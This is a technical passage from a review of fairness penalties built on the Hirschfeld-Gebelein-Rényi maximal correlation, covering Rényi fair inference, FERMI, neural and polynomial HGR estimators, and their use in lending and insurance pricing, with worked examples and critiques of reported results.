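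Baharlouei and colleagues reach this form by absorbing into λ a constant that depends on the group sizes. If q is the first group's share of applicants, the penalty equals λ × q(1 − q) × HGR² plus a term that does not change during training. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for equal groups but about 0.01 when one group is 1% of applicants. In the second case, a lender would need a λ about 25 times larger to put the same weight on HGR².

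This version needs about ε⁻² steps, so a tenfold smaller ε takes 100 times as many. No method that uses only gradients can improve on this rate for general problems of this kind, even without a fairness penalty, and Baharlouei and colleagues conclude that the fairness penalty adds negligible computation. The proof assumes that every label keeps some minimum total probability and that each step uses the whole dataset.

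The method extends directly to several attributes, such as sex and race, by treating them as one attribute whose values are the combinations. It also extends to equalized odds, where the penalty is the sum of the HGR² values computed separately for each true outcome. Lee and colleagues later described the method as limited to demographic parity, which overlooks the extension to equalized odds.

### Tests against Pearson and HSIC penalties

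Baharlouei and colleagues trained logistic regression on the Adult, Bank and German Credit data with one of three penalties: HGR, Pearson correlation or HSIC. For two groups, they measured fairness by p%, the lower approval rate divided by the higher, which is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. Without a penalty, p% was 31.49% between the sexes on Adult, even after they removed sex from the inputs, and 70.75% by marital status on Bank. On German Credit, approval rates without a penalty differed by more than 20 percentage points.

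The HGR penalty reduced accuracy less than the Pearson and HSIC penalties did at the same level of fairness, especially at high levels. On Adult and Bank, those two usually could not raise p% past a certain point, however large λ was. The paper's explanation is that removing linear correlation does not guarantee independence.

That explanation cannot be right when the sampled label is binary and there are two groups, because HGR then equals the absolute Pearson correlation. A Pearson penalty on the same probabilities would be zero for the same models as the HGR penalty. The plateau could come from differences in optimisation, or from applying the Pearson and HSIC penalties to another output, such as the signed distance to the decision boundary that Zafar and colleagues used. Neither would show that HGR is a better measure in this setting.

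The explanation is more plausible for the tests with more than two groups, which used sex and marital status on German Credit and sex and race on Adult. Any numbering of these combinations is arbitrary, and a linear measure can miss differences that do not follow it. The other two penalties again stalled before reaching parity. But the German Credit test set has only 200 customers. If they fell into four equal groups and the classifier's true approval rate were 70% for each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed rates.

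A small neural network on Adult gave these results with sex as the attribute:

| | p% | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.49% | 85.33% | 731 s |
| HGR penalty | 80.42% | 83.34% | 915 s |

With the penalty, the network just passes the four-fifths rule, but it loses two points of accuracy and takes 25% longer to train. The unpenalised network's p% is identical to the logistic regression's, which is unlikely for two different models, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The network was trained on batches of 128, which the convergence proof does not cover.

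### Several singular values

A penalty on HGR acts only on the strongest link between output and attribute. Suppose a lender with three groups and three loan outcomes has singular values of 0.4 and 0.3 after the 1. Lowering the 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the sum of squares from 0.25 to 0.17 but leaves HGR² at 0.16. Lee and colleagues object that using a single singular value limits the information in the penalty, and they use the leading k pairs of transformations instead. The objection does not apply to yes-or-no labels, because only one singular value is left after the 1. With more labels, a large enough λ on HGR alone still pushes every singular value after the 1 towards zero, because none of them can exceed HGR.

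The method of Lee, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *A Maximal Correlation Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, the journal version of the 2020 paper, works differently for categorical and continuous data. When all variables are categorical, it does not adjust a model step by step. It constructs k features of the input X, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others, that maximise the sum of

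Var(E[f(X) | Y]) − λ × Var(E[f(X) | S]).

The first term is the share of the feature's variance that the true outcome explains, and the second is the share that the sensitive attribute explains. For example, suppose repayment explains 16% of the variance in one feature and race explains 9%, while the figures for a second feature are 10% and 1%. The first feature scores higher when λ = 0 (0.16 versus 0.10), but the second scores higher when λ = 1 (0.09 versus 0.07).

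The search covers every function of the input, and it has an exact solution:

1. Count how often each combination of inputs occurs with each outcome and with each group, and form the matrices Q_Y and Q_S from the two tables.
2. Compute the leading eigenvectors of Q_YᵀQ_Y − λQ_SᵀQ_S, leaving out the one that corresponds to a constant.
3. Divide each entry by the square root of that input combination's probability, which gives the features f.
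4. Average each feature within each outcome and rescale the averages, which is one round of ACE and gives the functions g.
5. For a new person, predict the outcome with the largest P(y) × [1 + σ₂f₂(x)g₂(y) + …].

With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, there is a single useful feature. As λ grows, it approaches the ordinary prediction of repayment minus the part of that prediction that correlates with the predicted group.

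This approach needs enough people for each combination of inputs, so the experiments used very few inputs. The inputs were charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category for COMPAS, and age in decades and years of education for Adult. For demographic parity, Lee and colleagues compared their method with one that alters the training data before learning. Their method had a better trade-off between predictive performance and parity on Adult and a similar one on COMPAS, and its computation was at least ten times faster. For equalized odds, their method did better on Adult than training against an adversary, a second model trained to predict the sensitive attribute. A lender with dozens of inputs could not use the method directly, because most applicants would have a combination that occurs nowhere else in the data.

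The equalized-odds version penalises the dependence of the features on S and Y together, because a single matrix cannot express dependence conditional on Y. By the chain rule of mutual information, this amounts to rewarding prediction with weight 1 − λ and penalising the conditional dependence with weight λ. λ must stay below 1, which Lee and colleagues say is why the method covers a smaller range of trade-offs for equalized odds than for demographic parity.

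For continuous data, Lee and colleagues use a neural network with a penalty called Soft-HGR, which replaces the constraint that each transformation have variance 1 with a subtraction. For a single pair of transformations g and h with mean 0, it is the largest value of

E[g h] − ½ Var(g) Var(h).

If g and h have correlation ρ and standard deviations a and b, the Soft-HGR objective for one pair equals ρab − ½a²b². This is largest when ab = ρ, where it equals ρ²/2, so Soft-HGR with one pair is half of HGR². With k pairs, it is half the sum of the k largest squared singular values, excluding the first singular value, which is always 1. Two small networks represent g and h, and training alternates one step on the predictor with five steps on these networks.

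The test on Communities and Crime does not show the advantage of using several pairs, because g and h each had a single output and the test therefore used one singular value, as Rényi fair inference does. The 2022 version also omits the earlier comparison on HGR∞, in which Soft-HGR had no advantage over the density-based χ² penalty.

### All the singular values: FERMI

Lowy and colleagues penalise what they call exponential Rényi mutual information, or ERMI. It is the average, over everyone, of the ratio P(y, s)/(P(y)P(s)), minus 1. The name comes from Rényi's mutual information of order 2, which is the logarithm of that average. Written as a sum, ERMI is Σ P(y, s)²/(P(y)P(s)) − 1. This is χ², as Lowy and colleagues acknowledge, so the penalty is the one that Mary and colleagues proposed, with a new way of estimating it.

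The paper states that HGR is at most ERMI, and equal to it when there are two groups, but both statements should refer to HGR². A model with an ERMI of 0.1 can therefore have an HGR of up to 0.32, which matters to anyone setting a target.

The difficulty with small batches is that χ² contains squares and ratios of averages. Lowy and colleagues remove them with a simple identity. For any number a and any positive number b,

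a²/b = the largest value of 2wa − w²b over all w,

and the maximum is at w = a/b. Applying it to each term of χ², with a = P(y, s)/√P(s) and b = P(y), gives

χ² + 1 = max over W of Σ [2 W(s, y) P(y, s)/√P(s) − W(s, y)² P(y)].

The matrix W has one weight for each pair of group and label. For fixed weights, the expression is linear in P(y, s) and P(y), which are both averages over applicants. The whole sum is therefore an average of one term per applicant, and the term for a randomly chosen applicant is an unbiased estimate of it. The group shares P(s) do not depend on the model, so one pass over the data before training is enough to compute them.

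The best weight for a group and a label is the group's share of the people with that label, divided by the square root of its share of all applicants. In the two-group example with approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights for the first group are 0.85 for approval and 0.57 for refusal. The gradient on a first-group applicant's approval probability is then 0.8λ, and it is the same whether the batch contains one applicant or a thousand. (It is four times the gradient in Rényi fair inference only because that method absorbs the factor q(1 − q) into λ.)

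In each round, the paper's algorithm, FERMI, draws a batch, takes a gradient descent step on the model's parameters with the weights fixed, and takes a gradient ascent step on the weights. The weights retain information about who gets approved from one batch to the next, so chance gaps in opposite directions largely cancel instead of each adding to the penalty. The gradient estimates are unbiased for the min-max objective at the current weights, but while the weights lag behind the model, that objective's gradient is not exactly the gradient of χ².

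Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches a point with an average gradient of at most ε after processing about ε⁻⁵ examples, for any batch size. The bound rises to about ε⁻⁸ examples if some label's overall probability can shrink to zero. When each step uses the full dataset, about ε⁻² steps are enough, which matches the rate for the two-group version of Rényi fair inference. A second theorem covers the whole population, not just the training records, if the records are independent draws and there are enough of them, but it doesn't specify a number.

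### The reported comparisons

Lowy and colleagues first compared FERMI with about ten other methods by training logistic regression on Adult, using the full dataset at every step. FERMI had the lowest error at each level of unfairness, whether unfairness was measured by demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity (equalized odds for favourable true outcomes only). They suggest that their training objective is fundamentally better than earlier ones.

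For Rényi fair inference, this cannot be the reason, because both methods estimate Q by averaging the same probabilities over the same records, and HGR² equals χ² when there are two groups. With full data, the two objectives are then the same function of the model, so any difference between the curves must come from the step sizes, the number of steps, λ or another detail of the optimisation.

The comparisons with small batches or incomplete data are better evidence, because the unbiased estimate should help there. In one test, Lowy and colleagues hid the sex of a random 90% of the people in the Adult training data, leaving about 3,000 known cases. FERMI did slightly worse than with complete data, while the other methods did barely better than randomly replacing predictions with the majority label. Real gaps in such records are rarely random, since people who decline to state their race may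 differ from those who state it.

In another experiment, a neural network was trained to detect toxic comments, with comments mentioning Christians as one group and comments mentioning Muslims or Jews as the other. Unfairness was measured as the difference between the groups' false positive rates, the share of harmless comments the network flagged. FERMI did about as well as MinDiff, a kernel-based penalty from Google researchers, with batches of 128, and better with batches of 16.

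FERMI's largest advantage came on a task outside fairness. The training images were handwritten digits in colours that depended on the digit, and the test images were black and white. A network that relied on colour had a test error of about 80%. FERMI reduced this to about 30% by treating colour as the sensitive attribute and penalising dependence on it. At a batch size of 64, FERMI's error was more than 20 percentage points lower than that of the penalties of Mary, Baharlouei and their colleagues, and it was still lower than theirs with batches of over 1,000.

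The test with the most groups is the hardest to interpret. Lowy and colleagues divided the crime rates in Communities and Crime into three classes and used between 1 and 18 yes-or-no attributes at once. FERMI had the lowest error for a given level of unfairness, and its lead grew with the number of attributes. But 18 attributes define 262,144 groups, and the dataset has about 2,000 communities, so more than 99% of the groups are empty. Most of the remaining groups could contain a single community, whose observed approval rate is almost no evidence of the rate the model would give similar communities. At the upper end of the range, the test shows that the algorithm still runs, but not that its output is fair to every combination of attributes.

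### Applicants unlike the training data

All three penalties use the training records, and a model that satisfies parity on them may not satisfy it on other data. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, cite a study of US census data in which classifiers trained to be fair in one state lost both accuracy and fairness in others. They penalise the worst case by replacing the sum of squared entries of Q with the largest such sum among all matrices within a distance r of Q. The method keeps the convergence guarantee for any batch size.

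How much this changes depends on the distance used. If the distance is Euclidean and every matrix within r is allowed, the worst case is (√(1 + χ²) + r)². This depends on the model only through χ², and its gradient is the gradient of χ² multiplied by 1 + r/√(1 + χ²). With r = 0.5 and a model close to parity, the factor is about 1.5, so a lender could reach the same models with the ordinary penalty and a λ 1.5 times as large. Other distances give penalties that do not reduce to χ² in this way.

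### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Computing the HGR from sampled labels implicitly assumes that the lender approves each applicant at random, with probability equal to the applicant's score. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, so random approval would approve 55% of each, and the HGR of the sampled label is 0. The HGR of the score is 1, because no score occurs in both groups. If the lender instead approves everyone above 0.5, the approval rates are 100% in group A and 50% in group B.

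| Penalty | What it measures | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi fair inference (HGR²) | sampled label | 0 |
| FERMI (χ²) | sampled label | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, categorical data | group averages of the features | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Soft-HGR with one pair | features inside the network | 0.5 |

For Rényi fair inference and FERMI, both the penalty and its gradient are zero, so no value of λ would move the model away from these scores. The categorical method of Lee and colleagues has the same weakness, because its penalty is the variance of each feature's group averages. With a yes-or-no outcome, its score is a linear function of a single feature, so the penalty is zero when the groups have equal average scores. Step 5 of that method then predicts the more likely outcome, which is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

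Soft-HGR is computed from the network's internal features. These features determine the score, whose HGR with the group is 1, so their own HGR with the group is also 1. The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the network for g learns to separate a score of 0.55 from scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The density-based χ² penalty is computed from the score and would also be above zero.

The possible error depends on how close the scores are to 0 and 1. A decision at a threshold of 0.5 differs from the sampled label with probability equal to the smaller of the score and 1 minus the score. The demographic parity gap of the decisions therefore exceeds the gap of the sampled labels by at most the sum of the two groups' averages of this probability. In the example, these averages are 0.45 for group A and 0.15 for group B, so the gap could be as large as 0.6, and it is 0.5. If a model's scores are all below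 0.05 or above 0.95, the two gaps differ by at most 0.1.

A lender could make the assumption true by drawing each decision at random, but then two applicants with the same score of 0.55 could get different answers. The lender could instead keep the threshold and check the approval rates it produces on applicants who were not in the training data.

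## 2019 to 2026: neural networks that estimate the coefficient during training

The χ² penalty of Mary and colleagues needs a density estimate, and the penalties based on singular values need an attribute with few categories. In 2019 Grari and colleagues at Sorbonne University and the insurer AXA avoided both requirements by training small neural networks to measure the dependence while the predictor learns. One of their methods uses a single network to estimate χ², and the other uses a pair of networks in place of f and g to estimate HGR directly. *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020), the conference version, includes only the second method. In both methods the output is a number, such as a score or a predicted claim cost, and the attribute can be continuous.

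### One network for χ²

The single network relies on a formula called the dual form of χ²:

χ² = the largest value of E[t(Ŷ, S)] − E[t(Ŷ, S′) + t(Ŷ, S′)²/4] over all functions t,

where S′ is the attribute of another person, chosen at random. Write r for the ratio P(y, s)/(P(y)P(s)), which is 1 everywhere under independence. The best t for each pair of values is 2(r − 1), and that pair then contributes (r − 1)², weighted by P(y)P(s). These contributions add up to χ².

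If two equal groups have approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio r is 1.2 for approved people in the first group and refused people in the second, and 0.8 for everyone else. The best t is therefore 0.4 where r is 1.2 and −0.4 where r is 0.8. The first average is 0.08 and the second is 0.04. Their difference, 0.04, is χ², which equals the square of the HGR of 0.2.

A neural network computes t. Each training step pairs the batch's outputs once with their own attribute values and once with attribute values drawn independently from the data. It then updates the network's parameters to increase the difference between the averages over the two sets of pairs, and finally updates the predictor's parameters to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the estimate. The method needs no bandwidth or grid.

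A network can represent only some functions, so with unlimited data its estimate never exceeds the true χ². On jointly Gaussian variables, the estimate fell between HGR² and the true χ². Theory does not guarantee that it stays above HGR², so a low estimate does not prove that HGR is low. χ² is also a loose upper bound on HGR² when dependence is strong, which is why Grari and colleagues went on to estimate HGR itself.

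### Two networks for HGR

One training step of the two-network method, for a lender with scores and ages, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of, say, 200 applicants and compute their scores.
2. Pass each score through the network f and each age through the network g.
3. Subtract the batch mean from each network's 200 outputs and divide by the batch standard deviation. A tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.
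4. Average the products of the standardised outputs. This average, J, is the current estimate of HGR. Add λJ to the batch's prediction loss.
5. Move the parameters of f and g one step in the direction that raises J.
6. Move the predictor's parameters one step in the direction that lowers the prediction loss plus λJ.

Suppose f increases with the score, and g is high for young and old people and low for middle-aged people. Step 6 then lowers the scores of young and old people and raises those of middle-aged people. If the dependence takes another shape, step 5 adjusts f and g to match.

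The gradients in steps 5 and 6 also account for how the batch mean and variance change, which Grari and colleagues say avoids oscillations. If the predictor's gradient treated the variance as fixed, moving the scores closer together would appear to reduce J, but standardising the next batch would undo the reduction.

The networks f and g carry over from one batch to the next, like the weights in FERMI, so a chance pattern in one batch has little effect on the estimate in the next. However, f and g lag behind the predictor, and J then understates the dependence. Later versions take several steps on f and g for each step on the predictor.

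To test the estimator alone, Grari and colleagues generated 500 pairs from each of four nonlinear patterns with a Pearson correlation of 0 and, without noise, a true HGR of 1. The neural estimate reached 1 on all four, while the density-based estimate and RDC were below 1 on the two patterns with jumps or rapid swings. With noise added, the neural estimate was always the highest. Grari and colleagues took the highest estimate to be the closest to the truth, reasoning that networks cannot exceed the true HGR. That is true over the full distribution, but with only 500 points flexible functions can fit noise and give an estimate above the true HGR, so only the noise-free comparison is convincing.

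*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate converges to the true HGR as the sample grows, if the variables are bounded and the networks are large enough. The proof assumes that training finds the best parameters. It gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the error for a given sample size.

### Equalized residuals

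Equalized odds is hard to apply when the true outcome is continuous, because few people share exactly the same outcome. Grari and colleagues instead use equalized residuals, which requires the prediction error Ŷ − Y to be independent of S. The method stays the same except that f receives the error instead of the prediction.

Their example is car insurance, where young drivers have higher claims. Demographic parity requires the same average price at every age, so older drivers pay more than their claims cost and younger drivers pay less. Equalized residuals, in their account, only requires that the overall error not differ much between ages, so young drivers can be charged more.

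Requiring the error to be independent of the group is stricter than requiring it to average zero in each group. Suppose young drivers make a €1,000 claim with probability 0.2 and older drivers with probability 0.1, and everyone pays their expected cost, €200 or €100. The error averages zero in both groups, but it is always +200 or −800 for a young driver and +100 or −900 for an older one. The error therefore identifies the group, and HGR is 1, its maximum. Equalized residuals is better suited to outcomes that a model can predict closely than to rare claims.

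### Results on prices, poverty and crime

The conference version includes a simulated household insurer. Homes are largest for policyholders aged 40 and smaller for younger and older ones, so floor area and age have a Pearson correlation of 0. Costs depend on floor area and the age of the building, but not directly on the policyholder's age. The results for demographic parity were:

| λ | HGR between price and age | Mean squared error |
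|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1,229 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 1,476 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1,861 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 1,938 |

At the highest λ, the average price is close to €226 at every age, and the error is 58% higher than without the penalty. The insurer has lost much of the predictive information in floor area, even though floor area does affect the cost.

A similar simulation in the 2019 version compares the methods for equalized residuals at the same HGR of 0.295. The two-network method raised the error by 67%, the neural χ² method by 80%, and the density-based χ² penalty of Mary and colleagues by 98%.

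The models are tested on three real datasets. The first covers about 74,000 US census tracts, where the target is child poverty and the sensitive attribute is the percentage of women. The second covers 36,311 French motor policies, where the target is average claim cost and the sensitive attribute is the driver's age. The third covers the 1,994 areas in Communities and Crime, where the target is violent crime and the sensitive attribute is the share of an ethnic group. Each cell gives the mean squared error and then the neural estimate of HGR, averaged over five random splits.

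| Data and criterion | No penalty | Density-based χ² | Two-network HGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, demographic parity | 0.274, 0.212 | 0.541, 0.075 | 0.526, 0.057 |
| Motor, demographic parity | 0.945, 0.201 | 0.979, 0.077 | 0.971, 0.072 |
| Crime, demographic parity | 0.384, 0.732 | 0.778, 0.371 | 0.781, 0.356 |
| Census, equalized residuals | 0.274, 0.157 | 0.408, 0.092 | 0.334, 0.068 |
| Motor, equalized residuals | 0.945, 0.145 | 1.019, 0.111 | 0.991, 0.102 |
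| Crime, equalized residuals | 0.384, 0.472 | 0.579, 0.381 | 0.583, 0.382 |

The two-network method has a clear advantage only on the census data with equalized residuals. Elsewhere the difference between the two penalties is within the spread between runs or close to it. The neural χ² method, which appears only in the 2019 version, usually had results between theirs. On the census data with demographic parity, it reached a lower estimated χ² than the two-network method (0.002 against 0.003) but a higher HGR (0.069 against 0.057).

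The errors are measured on normalised targets. If these targets have variance 1, as seems likely from the figures, predicting the average for everyone gives an error of about 1. The unpenalised motor model then explains 5.5% of the variance in claims, and the model with the demographic parity penalty explains about 3%. Two of the motor models for equalized residuals are no more accurate than predicting the average claim for every driver.

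The two-network method penalises HGR, so Grari and colleagues added FairQuant, a measure that does not favour the method. FairQuant sorts the test records by the sensitive attribute, cuts them into 50 equal groups, and averages the distance between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. For demographic parity on the crime data, FairQuant fell from 0.353 to 0.039 with the two-network method and to 0.064 with the density-based penalty. Grari and colleagues write that the two-network method has the best FairQuant on all three datasets, but on the motor data its 0.006 is worse than the 0.004 of a neural penalty on mutual information. The 2019 version gave 0.002 instead of 0.006, so the claim was apparently not updated when the number changed. FairQuant checks only averages, so it cannot confirm full independence.

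The method is still a baseline for newer penalties, for example in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025). However, Giuliani and Lombardi found that it often did slightly worse than other HGR penalties, and they suspect that it overestimates the correlation.

### Why predicting the attribute is not enough

The more common neural approach trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the output, while the predictor learns to make that prediction as inaccurate as possible. If the adversary's loss is squared error, its best prediction is the average attribute among people with the same output, E[S | Ŷ]. Once that average is the same for every output, the adversary can do no better than predict the overall average, and the predictor cannot increase the adversary's error any further.

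Equal averages do not imply independence. In the three-age example, the age code averages 0 among both approved and refused applicants, so the adversary detects no dependence, even though HGR is 1. Grari and colleagues prove that a squared-error adversary detects exactly the dependence that HGR would detect if g had to be linear, and a linear g cannot square the age code.

In one example, the output reveals the square of a Gaussian attribute but not its sign, so HGR is 1. If the attribute has mean 0, the adversary detects no dependence. If the mean is half a standard deviation from 0, the correlation it can find is between 0.34 and 0.61.

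Some adversaries avoid this weakness. With two groups coded 0 and 1, the average attribute is the probability of belonging to the second group, so equal averages mean independence. *FairITR* (2026), a paper on learning rules that assign treatments to individuals, proves a matching result for two groups and logarithmic loss, the usual loss for predicting categories. An adversary trained with logarithmic loss to output a probability for each age band would also detect the three-age pattern, because those probabilities differ between approved and refused applicants.

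The experiments only partly support the theory. On the census data, a standard adversary had an error of 0.727 and an HGR of 0.097, compared with 0.526 and 0.057 for the two-network method, but the adversary's error varied by 0.264 between runs. On the motor data, the HGR values were almost the same, at 0.076 and 0.072.

### Penalising an internal representation

The same two networks can act on the inside of a model. In the design of Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, an encoder turns each person's inputs into a representation Z, a list of 64 numbers, and another network makes the prediction from Z. The network f receives all 64 numbers, g receives the attribute, and training minimises

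prediction loss + λ × HGR(Z, S).

The sensitive attribute S can also be a list, such as age and sex together. The prediction is a function of the representation Z, so its HGR with S is at most HGR(Z, S). The same bound holds for the output of any other model whose only input is Z. If HGR(Z, S) is 0.05, S explains at most 0.25% of the variance in anything a later model computes from Z. A penalty on the first model's output does not guarantee this bound for a second model.

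This condition is stricter than parity of the output, so one would expect it to reduce accuracy. In a simulation where one input depended on the sine of the attribute, the penalty lowered HGR(Z, S) from 0.52 to 0.05 and accuracy from 79% to 68%. The paper calls this loss of accuracy slight. Without the penalty, the network g learned the sine function almost exactly.

On real data, the representation penalty did at least as well as the output penalty in most cases. The first two columns below give accuracy and then HGR for classifiers with a continuous sensitive attribute.

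| Penalty | COMPAS | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7%, 0.363 | 82.1%, 0.112 |
| HGR of the output | 59.7%, 0.147 | 79.9%, 0.082 |
| HGR of the representation | 60.2%, 0.063 | 80.8%, 0.041 |

On the census, motor and crime data, the two penalties gave nearly identical results. The representation penalty outperformed the output penalty most on images of handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in training but not in the test. When the link between colour and digit was strongest, test accuracy was 48% without a penalty, 57% with the output penalty, and 73% with the representation penalty.

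The guarantee for later models depends on the true HGR(Z, S), but training gives only the correlation that one pair of networks found. A larger model trained on Z might find a pattern that f and g missed. The lender can test for this by freezing the encoder, training a new and larger f and g from scratch, and measuring their correlation on records that neither pair has seen.

### Preparing data for someone else's model

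A company that shares data may not know what models the recipients will train. Sohn and colleagues, who consider it unnecessarily strict to make the data fully independent of the attribute, instead transform the inputs, and optionally the labels, so that a model trained on the transformed data has low dependence on the attribute. Each training step has four parts:

1. Transform the data with the current version of the transformation.
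2. Move a predictor one step towards predicting the transformed labels from the transformed inputs.
3. Move a third network one step towards the χ² between the predictions and the attribute, using the dual form of χ².
4. Adjust the transformation to lower the prediction loss plus λ times χ², with a growing charge if the data move further from the originals than a set limit.

This protects a later model only if that model belongs to a class that the company's own predictor covers and its output does not change abruptly with its inputs, which excludes models based on decision trees. The reduction in HGR for the company's model must also exceed a sum that includes a √(2 − 2ρ) term for each model, where ρ is the HGR between that model's predictions and the training labels.

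That last condition is very hard to meet. If an ordinary model's HGR with sex is 0.3, the reduction cannot exceed 0.3, so the two square roots must add up to less than that. If the square roots are equal, both models must have an HGR of about 0.99 with the labels. A classifier that is right 85% of the time on the Adult data has an HGR of about 0.6 with the labels, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a task like that one, although the method may still work.

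In the experiments, the transformation often made separately trained models fairer. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces equally well for men and women. The transformation lowered a smaller, separately trained network's equalized-odds score, where 0 is parity, by 0.229 from 0.342, while its AUC (a measure of how well scores rank people, with 1 as the best) fell from 0.981 to 0.973. A competing method that adapts images to one frozen classifier lowered that classifier's equalized-odds score by 0.190 but left the smaller network's almost unchanged. On census data with five kinds of later model, the results were slightly better overall than those of other pre-processing methods and slightly worse than those of methods that build fairness into the final model.

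The transformation needs each person's sensitive attribute, and new applicants' data must go through it too. A lender that may not use sex in its decisions would have to ask applicants their sex to transform their data. The transformation can also change what the data depict. In a smile-recognition task, it made women in the photographs smile less and men smile more.

### Insurance premiums

Since December 2012, EU rules have barred insurers from using gender to set prices. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, explain that a car's colour and model combined with the driver's occupation can still reveal the driver's gender. Premiums and age are both continuous, so HGR is a natural measure of the dependence between them. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) uses the density-based version of HGR to measure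 how strongly a motor premium, or one component of it, depends on a sensitive attribute.

Demographic parity conflicts with the traditional principle of actuarial fairness, under which premiums should reflect the expected cost of the insured risk (*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, 2025). Suppose half of an insurer's drivers are young and cost €800 a year on average, and the other half are older and cost €400. Parity leads to a price of about €600 for everyone. A competitor that charges older drivers €450 will attract them, leaving the first insurer with young drivers who cost €200 more than they pay. A parity rule avoids this problem, called adverse selection, only if it binds every insurer in the market. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) describes an adversary that acts on a representation and reports that reaching parity often reduces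 accuracy by an unacceptable amount.

Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki also object to applying such penalties only in the last stage of insurance pricing. Traditional pricing first condenses a customer's address and car into separate risk scores and then combines them. Correcting the bias only when the scores are combined can discard useful information in them. Their method instead trains one network to produce the address and car components and the pure premium together, under a single fairness penalty.

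Converting the pure premium into a commercial premium can reintroduce the dependence. *OptiGrad* (Grari and Detyniecki, 2024) optimises the factor, between 1.2 and 1.6, by which an insurer multiplies the pure premium, to maximise the margin while enough customers accept the quote. With a conventional optimiser, price depended most on age when about 23% or 27% of customers accepted, and less at acceptance rates in between.

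They then added a two-network HGR penalty on the final price. On 46,129 partly synthetic car insurance quotes, the HGR between price and age fell from 0.15 to 0.07, and the HGR between price and employment status fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The trade-off between margin and acceptance hardly changed except at the largest λ. They measured HGR with RDC. With its usual 20 random features and about 9,000 test quotes, RDC can average up to about 0.05 for a two-valued attribute that is independent of the price, so the remaining 0.06 for employment could be mostly noise.

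## 2023 to 2025: polynomial estimates and tests of how far the estimators agree

Grari and Detyniecki trained their pricing model against one estimator of HGR and measured the result with another. By then, a lender could estimate HGR with a density estimate, two neural networks, RDC or ACE, which can all return different values for the same records. Giuliani and Lombardi added an estimator that restricts f and g to polynomials and compared it with most of the others. Their 2023 indicator of unequal averages, Generalized Disparate Impact, had already used the same restriction.

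### Polynomials in place of f and g

For a score ŷ and an age s, the estimator uses

f(ŷ) = α₁ŷ + α₂ŷ² + … + α_h ŷ^h and g(s) = β₁s + β₂s² + … + β_k s^k.

The user picks the degrees h and k. The estimate is the highest Pearson correlation between f and g in the sample over all choices of coefficients. In the three-age example, a polynomial of degree 1 in age gives an estimate of 0, and degree 2 gives 1 because the squared age code determines the decision.

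Giuliani and Lombardi turn the search into a least-squares problem. If two standardised variables have correlation ρ, predicting one as r times the other has a mean squared error of 1 − 2ρr + r². This is smallest at r = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ², so the functions with the highest correlation are also those with the smallest prediction error. After subtracting the mean from every power, they solve

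minimise over α and β: the average of (f(ŷ) − g(s))², subject to Var g(S) = 1.

Without the variance condition, setting every coefficient to zero would give a perfect fit. The function f needs no such condition because its scale includes the factor r. At the solution, the standard deviation of f is the estimate of HGR.

They solve this with a general-purpose numerical optimiser. I think a closed-form solution exists, although Giuliani (2025) writes in *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning*, the thesis behind the paper, that there is none. The problem is canonical correlation analysis on the powers of the score and the powers of the age, which reduces to finding the singular values of an h × k matrix, as in Viswanath and Clifford's method. The running times below are therefore probably longer than the two-polynomial estimator needs.

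A faster version uses one polynomial at a time. It finds the polynomial of the score that correlates best with untransformed age, then the polynomial of age that correlates best with the untransformed score, and keeps the higher correlation. Each step is an ordinary polynomial regression, which standard software solves almost 100 times faster than the optimiser and can differentiate directly. This version cannot detect a circular relationship, where both variables need squaring. When the decision is yes or no, it loses nothing by transforming only one variable, because every function of a two-valued variable is linear in that variable.

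In the two-polynomial version, training holds the coefficients at their best values and differentiates the correlation with respect to the scores. This gives the correct gradient if the best f and g are unique up to sign and scale, for the same reason as in Rényi fair inference.

### Choosing the degree

On the same data, raising the polynomial's degree can only increase the estimate or leave it unchanged, because the search at a higher degree includes every polynomial of lower degree. A quadratic, for example, is a cubic whose cubic coefficient is zero. With n applicants of different ages, a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every point, so the estimate overfits the sample and equals 1.

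Giuliani and Lombardi computed the estimate for all polynomial degrees from 1 to 7 on three datasets, between a sensitive attribute and the recorded outcome. Across these degrees, it varied by roughly 0.1 on the US census tracts and by less than 0.05 on Communities and Crime. They conclude that degrees near 3 are the best compromise, since lower degrees miss some dependence and higher ones add little. On Adult, degree 2 was enough for age, and the degree for income made no difference because income has only two values in that dataset.

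Degree 3 suits smooth relationships like these, but not sharp cut-offs. Take the lender who approves exactly the middle third of ages, where the true HGR is 1. If ages are spread evenly, the polynomial estimates with unlimited data are:

| Degree for age | Estimated HGR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.88 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.92 |

A higher-degree polynomial also fits more noise. For a yes-or-no decision that is independent of age, a sample of 200 applicants typically gives an estimate of about 0.12 at degree 3 and 0.16 at degree 5.

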